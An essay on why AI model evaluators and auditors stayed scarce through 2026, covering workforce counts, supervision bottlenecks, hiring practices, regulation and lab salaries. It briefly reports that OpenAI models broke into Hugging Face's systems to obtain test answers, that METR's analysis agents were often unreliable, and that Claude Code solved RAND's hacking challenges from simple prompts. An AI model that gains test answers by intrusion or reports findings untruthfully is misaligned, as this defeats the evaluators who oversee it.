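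CSET's later work makes the pool of AI workers look more specialised than older counts did. In 2026 CSET counted only people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, not those who just use AI tools at work. It estimated that the United States had about 519,000 such workers in March 2026, fewer than in previous estimates.

Even that narrower figure is far larger than the 23 researchers the British institute had in early 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 of those workers could test a frontier model well, and that one in 20 of the able ones would take a government job. That gives 519 able people and 26 willing ones, barely enough for one institute. If better terms raised the willing share to one in five, there would be about 100 candidates, without anyone learning anything new. But if only one in 20,000 had the skill, there would be just 26 able people in the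 whole country, and higher salaries could not have increased that number by November 2023.

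## Why do evaluators still report a shortage in 2026?

If an able engineer can learn most of this work within a year, a shortage that began in 2023 should have eased by 2026. Newcomers now have free software and courses that didn't exist at the start, and some employers pay very well. Yet evaluators still say they can't find enough people. This is evidence against the view that testing is ordinary engineering, but its strength depends on which skill is scarce and what keeps able people out.

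METR has about 35 staff and offers salaries of up to $503,000, nearly three times the highest pay that Reuters found for senior posts at the British institute in 2024. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in summer 2026 that METR could raise the money to grow many times over but was limited by a shortage of people. METR researcher Neev Parikh said the shortage already restricted how many questions METR could study, and that he would be very happy to see ten times as many people in the field. Both remarks appear in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the Business Insider article.

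People who want outside auditors for AI companies expect the same shortage. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff a demanding audit system, and that training more may take longer than many realise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of those skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs audit standards, called continuous auditing very demanding but thought the difficulty could be overcome. Auditors also have to judge whether a company has kept its safety promises, so the shortage is partly of people who understand corporate governance.

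### Many beginners, few supervisors

In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from labs, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. They said there were plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so organisations look for recruits who need almost no supervision. The hardest skill to develop was "research taste", the ability to spot promising questions, keep projects to a sensible size and decide what to do first without constant guidance.

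*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of material collected in April 2026, describes the same imbalance. It projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants.

The two sources are not independent, because the review relies heavily on the MATS interviews for its claims about senior researchers. The review also warns that much of the available material on hiring is outdated or unreliable. MATS describes its report as a summary of impressions, not a quantitative study. The organisation trains researchers and asks readers for donations, so it has a reason to find that the field needs more training. But it mostly produces juniors, so it gains little by reporting that employers have too many of them. Both sources cover all AI safety research, only some of which is testing.

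A lack of supervisors could keep a field short of staff for years even if beginners learn quickly. In an invented example, 30 people can supervise, each trains two newcomers at a time, and a newcomer needs three years before supervising anyone else. After three years there are 90 supervisors. If employers needed 30 at the start and their needs doubled every year, they now want 240. Another thousand applicants would not increase the number of supervisors, but experienced research managers from universities or other industries could, if they could learn the subject on the job.

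### Running a test has become easier

RAND, the policy research nonprofit, first gave a set of hacking challenges to people who had chatbots to help them. It then gave the same challenges to Claude Code (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*).

| | Earlier study | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Novices and technical users, some with a security background | Claude Code, with a person stepping in when a process hung |
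| Models | Leading chatbots of August 2025 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Result | Almost no success on the harder challenges, and no statistically significant benefit from AI | Every challenge solved, for less than $20 in total |

The retest used simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. RAND concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges.

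RAND used newer models and also had them work as agents instead of answering a person's questions, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more. The retest also tested whether a novice could attack a system, not measure a model, but in this case the two tasks are nearly the same. An official who wanted to know if these models could solve the challenges would have found out by using plain prompts and a commercially available product. In 2023, the same official could easily have picked a popular agent and got a score that was too low.

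A perfect score creates a different problem, because it doesn't show how much more the model could do. Sperisen and colleagues think hacking tests now need people actively defending the target. Such tests cost more and are harder to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. The RAND team also saw one model save time by using progress a different model had already made on the same target. They discuss this as a danger in real attacks, but it could also mislead testers who don't reset the target between runs, because the second model would get credit for the first one's work.

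AI now does much of the reading too, with less certain results. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a test. METR's investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and the models' message board had left another 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts that the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis, which cost roughly $400,000, and were left unsure whether the agents had told them the truth. METR described the agents as often unreliable. A beginner can start a hundred such agents as easily as an expert can, so the investigators' experience was useful mainly for deciding which findings to believe.

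Interviewees in the MATS study noticed something similar in programming. Senior engineers noticed and corrected badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accepted it and produced work that somebody had to rewrite. Interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. If they are right, AI is removing the easier parts of the job faster than it is removing the need for experienced people.

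### Designing a test has not

METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers publicly available models and abilities that could speed up AI research. In one task, the models did an evaluator's job by designing new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On work that a computer can check, such as coding, they were still improving exponentially.

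The result fits the idea that evaluators are short of judgement, since a model that can write a scaffold and run a test still could not produce a test that METR's researchers wanted. The strength of this evidence depends on how many designs the researchers scored and how they would have scored designs by people. They may also have rejected some competent ideas because METR had already tried them or had no use for them.

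People don't necessarily need years to learn what models can't yet do. Agents had also done badly at stocking a vending machine, which takes no rare talent in a human. The comparison between models and METR's staff therefore helps identify which part of the work AI has not taken over, but it doesn't show how many engineers could learn that part.

Evaluators also need new designs more often than they used to. By February 2026, METR had already expanded the set of tasks behind its time horizon measurements, and the best models were close to solving all of them. The next set needed longer tasks, which are more expensive. At METR's old bounty rate, a two-hour task cost $600 and a 200-hour task would cost $60,000. That doesn't include paying a skilled person to spend five weeks on the task to measure how long it really takes.

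The job has also widened. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced regular assessments of the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. These cover each company as a whole rather than a single model, and combine test results with evidence from real use and information requested from the company. An engineer who learned in 2024 to test models on tasks that take a person a few hours would have had little practice at such assessments. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes AI systems as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. People can learn each method in months and still fall behind if they must keep learning new ones.

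### More customers

Demand has grown at the same time. Governments, companies and even religious groups have asked METR for help understanding or testing AI. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires outside auditors to check whether AI developers keep their own safety promises. Bramwell (2026) objected in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* that the law calls for a profession that does not exist.

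A bill in Massachusetts would go further. Irwin reports that it would require annual audits of whether companies follow their safety practices, and an independent evaluation of each model's catastrophic risk about every four months. Members of Congress Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are preparing a federal bill with a transition period in which the government would do some of the work until there are enough independent auditors.

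As a rough estimate, if the Massachusetts rules covered ten models and each evaluation took five people six weeks, three evaluations per model each year would add up to 30 evaluations, or 180 weeks of work for a team of five. At 45 working weeks a year, that would occupy four teams, or 20 people. Evaluations under one state's law would then take more than half as many people as METR employs, without counting the annual audits.

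Yet 20 people is a tiny number compared with the roughly 519,000 AI workers that CSET counted in the United States. Growing demand can explain why the existing evaluators have too much work, but it can't by itself explain why so few other AI workers have joined them. Something else must be slowing recruitment, whether a lack of skill, a lack of interest or employers' choices.

### Are the labs outbidding everyone?

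Chris Painter, METR's president, told Business Insider that METR's pay is close to what AI companies offer, except that it can't give staff shares. He thought more company employees might join METR if there were a clear system of regulation, and that the field could then expand very quickly. If he is right, many of the people METR wants already have the skills and work at AI companies. This is a prediction, though, and METR would benefit from such regulation.

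There are signs that the pool he described exists. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI labs signed an open letter warning that AI might be developing faster than people could control it. If one in 20 could do METR's work, that would be 65 people, almost twice METR's staff. Most have presumably stayed at the labs, perhaps for the shares or because they believe they can do more good there.

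A few researchers have left the labs. Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. His reasons, given in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), are that competition pushes every company to invest too little in safety and that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI that is smarter than people. Josh Engels left Google for independent safety research at about the same time (International Business Times, *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google*, 2026). Two departures are too few to show how many people stay at the labs for the money, but they do show that some people will leave. Benton resembles many of the recruits of 2023, who seem to have cared more about the work than the pay.

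### Employers set the bar

Employers who report a shortage have also decided who counts as qualified. Interviewees in the MATS Research report trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or that of a trusted colleague, more than any other evidence, including interviews, credentials and publications. They gave a lot of weight to evaluations from known AI safety researchers but little to references from ordinary professors, because professors routinely call their students brilliant.

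Relying on references is a sensible way to avoid bad hires when nobody has time to supervise them, but it may make an excellent engineer from a bank look unqualified because they have no contacts in AI safety. The employer then reports a shortage of talent, when part of the reason is that capable candidates lack references. Some interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let employers screen four or five times as many candidates and judge strangers by what they could do.

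Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the same small circle in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He finds that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that promotes independent testing, share funders linked to effective altruism, and that some of the same people appear on their boards. One METR board member, for example, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. He argues that such groups are not really independent, but doesn't discuss whether their staff are good at testing. If he is right about the ties, a candidate who fails to impress one of these employers may find that the next one has consulted the same people.

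Strict selection loses able people even when the selectors make no mistakes. If 1,000 people apply to a fellowship and 100 of them could do the work well, a programme that takes 30 must turn away at least 70 good candidates. It will turn away more in practice, because even the best assessment methods predict performance only moderately well. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. We can't tell from acceptance rates whether most applicants really are unsuitable or the programmes' standards are too high.

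A high hiring bar may be justified. A newcomer who believes a model's falsely low score can do more harm than an unfilled job, and METR's staff have seen more of these failures than almost anyone. Employers in the MATS interviews also distinguished people who run experiments well under close supervision from people who can work alone, and said that a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell them apart. So many employers are unlikely to have invented that distinction, but they can't know how many of the people they rejected would have learned to work alone within a year.

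### How far back does the shortage go?

A shortage in 2026 doesn't prove there was one in 2023. Much of the current demand comes from laws and audit proposals that did not exist then, and the hardest design problems come from models that solve nearly every task evaluators already have. GPT-4's agents failed most of ARC Evals' 12 tasks, so evaluators in 2023 didn't need a 200-hour task to find a model's limits.

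Research judgement may have been scarce for longer. METR was already short of experienced machine learning researchers in 2024. Yet MATS, asked about its May 2024 report on hiring, replied that people who create new lines of research had previously been in less demand. It said most organisations had one founder who set the agenda and staff who carried it out. That arrangement would have suited a government team in 2023, which could have had one or two people choose the tests and hired ordinary engineers for the rest.

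Growing demand and harder measurement explain why the shortage persists better than slow learning does, because both can increase the need for skilled evaluators faster than even a quick-learning workforce can meet it. A lack of supervisors then limits how quickly employers can respond, and the labs' shares and the employers' own caution shrink the pool of candidates. None of the sources measures how much each factor contributes. For every vacancy, employers could publish how many applicants failed a realistic work test and how many passed but turned the job down. These figures would help show whether the problem is a lack of skill or the terms of the job.
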